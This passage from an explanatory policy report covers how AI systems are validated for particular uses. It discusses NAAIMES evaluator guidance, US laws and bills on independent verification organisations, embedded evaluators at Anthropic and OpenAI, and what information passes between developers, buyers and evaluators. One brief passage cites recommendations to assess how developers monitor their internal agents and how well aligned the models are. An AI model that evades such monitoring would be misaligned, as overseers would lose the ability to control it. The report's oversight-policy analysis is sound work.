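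Government institutes are better placed to test threat scenarios, which may involve secret information, than to visit every school that uses a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In July 2026 it issued its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

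The guidance tells evaluators to decide why they are testing before choosing a benchmark. They should then record whether the benchmark directly measures the ability they care about, measures something related, or predicts a real outcome. If a language model grades the answers, they should compare its grades with people's on a representative sample. Test conditions should be as close as practical to real use, so an evaluator for the bank would use whole complaint letters rather than multiple-choice questions about banking.

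The network limited this first document to automated tests of models with existing benchmarks. It left out red teaming, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps people. It also left out how to interpret results, where an evaluator would have to justify applying a score to a school. The guidance is therefore more useful for preparing for validation than for carrying it out.

Members have started to fill some of the gaps. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute published advice on testing whole systems, including building realistic test environments. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to work out first which results would change a decision, and to begin with lightweight tests. That seems right for the school, which has little reason to pay for a precise answer if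 no plausible result would stop it from using the chatbot.

### Independent verification organisations

Several US legislatures hope to create independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed bodies of experts that would judge whether AI systems meet set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues list the laws and proposals, including one for ordinary audits.

| Measure | Status by October 2026 | What it does |
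|---|---|---|
| **California SB 813** | Law | Lets organisations apply for IVO status; requires no company to use one |
| **Connecticut HB 5222** | Law | Starts a pilot with up to five IVOs that assess AI systems |
| **Illinois SB 315** | Law | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| **Virginia HB 797** | Law | Orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful |
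| **Ohio HB 628** | Bill | Would create a voluntary licence |
| **Great American AI Act** | Federal discussion draft | Would license IVOs to audit frontier models twice a year |
| **FRONTIER AI Act** | Federal bill | Would require very large frontier developers to undergo assessment twice a year |

The Illinois law and the two federal proposals focus on models and catastrophic risks, so they would give the school and the bank little evidence about quizzes or complaints. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a newsletter, describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits, which are a form of verification.

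Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to also evaluate products in use when the risk justifies it. A model that screens job applicants may need an independent evaluation, while the same model drafting emails may not. In their example, an evaluator with expertise in education would assess an AI tutor built on a frontier model, and the developer, schools, teachers and parents would each receive the findings that concern them.

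Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the company that sells the tutor would pay into a compulsory fund, and an independent administrator, not the company, would choose the evaluator. They point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid for ratings of their own securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the result. IVOs would submit a plan before testing and be paid for completing it, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more faults.

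An IVO could also report "insufficient evidence", so a company could not pass simply by withholding information. This is one of the proposal's best features. If the only possible results were "pass" and "fail", an evaluator who had seen half the records and found nothing wrong would be under pressure to pass the product.

Many of the proposal's supporting institutions, such as the fund's administrator and bodies to certify evaluators, don't exist yet. The process may also be too slow. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading labs release new models about every two months, and they want evaluators to review their findings after each new version. If bidding, testing and the company's reply took four months, a report on the tutor could be two versions out of date when it was published. Like the school, evaluators would need quick checks between full trials.

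Two of the four authors, Schwartz and Waters, run FRAME, so they have a stake in more evaluation of this kind. Their argument that current laws neglect everyday uses is still easy to check against the laws.

### Why access is not evidence

Outside evaluators have often had restricted access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

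Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the main objection in its title. An evaluator who can read every internal document still needs a claim to test, a method that could show that the claim is false, and freedom to publish the result. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and receive no payment that depends on their findings.

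OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

Embedded evaluators also can't see the school or the bank, but they can validate one important use, the developer's own. AI companies run agents on their own computers, with known staff, tasks and safeguards, so this use is as specific as a hospital's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with how developers monitor these agents, what the agents have permission to do, and how well aligned the models are. It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

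### What information has to pass along the supply chain?

Whoever does the validation, the school and the bank need information from the developer, and the developer needs some from them. TechNet wants documentation of a model's origin, training data, architecture and components, as a "chain of custody" that lets buyers find inherited risks. A buyer validating a particular use needs more than this documentation.

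| From | To | Information |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | School and bank | Version, known limits, excluded uses, test conditions and error rates, and notice of changes |
| **School and bank** | Developer | Intended use, users, serious incidents and kinds of error that the developer's tests missed |
| **Developer** | Independent evaluator | Confidential details of training, testing and safeguards, under security controls |
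| **School and bank** | Independent evaluator | Complaints, records of use, and how staff check or overrule the output |
| **Independent evaluator** | Everyone affected | What the evaluation covered, what it found and what it could not assess |

Some of this information has to stay private. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company under assessment and the body that oversees IVOs, and publishing a shorter statement of the scope, result and limits. The bank would learn how the model performs in its own work without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Evaluators may also have to withhold test questions to keep them out of training data.

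A customer should settle these matters before it buys, while it can still choose another supplier. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment insurance agency depended on an outside developer to answer requests for data about its algorithm. When the state's auditors made such a request, the agency failed to supply complete and credible data in time, which hampered later audits.
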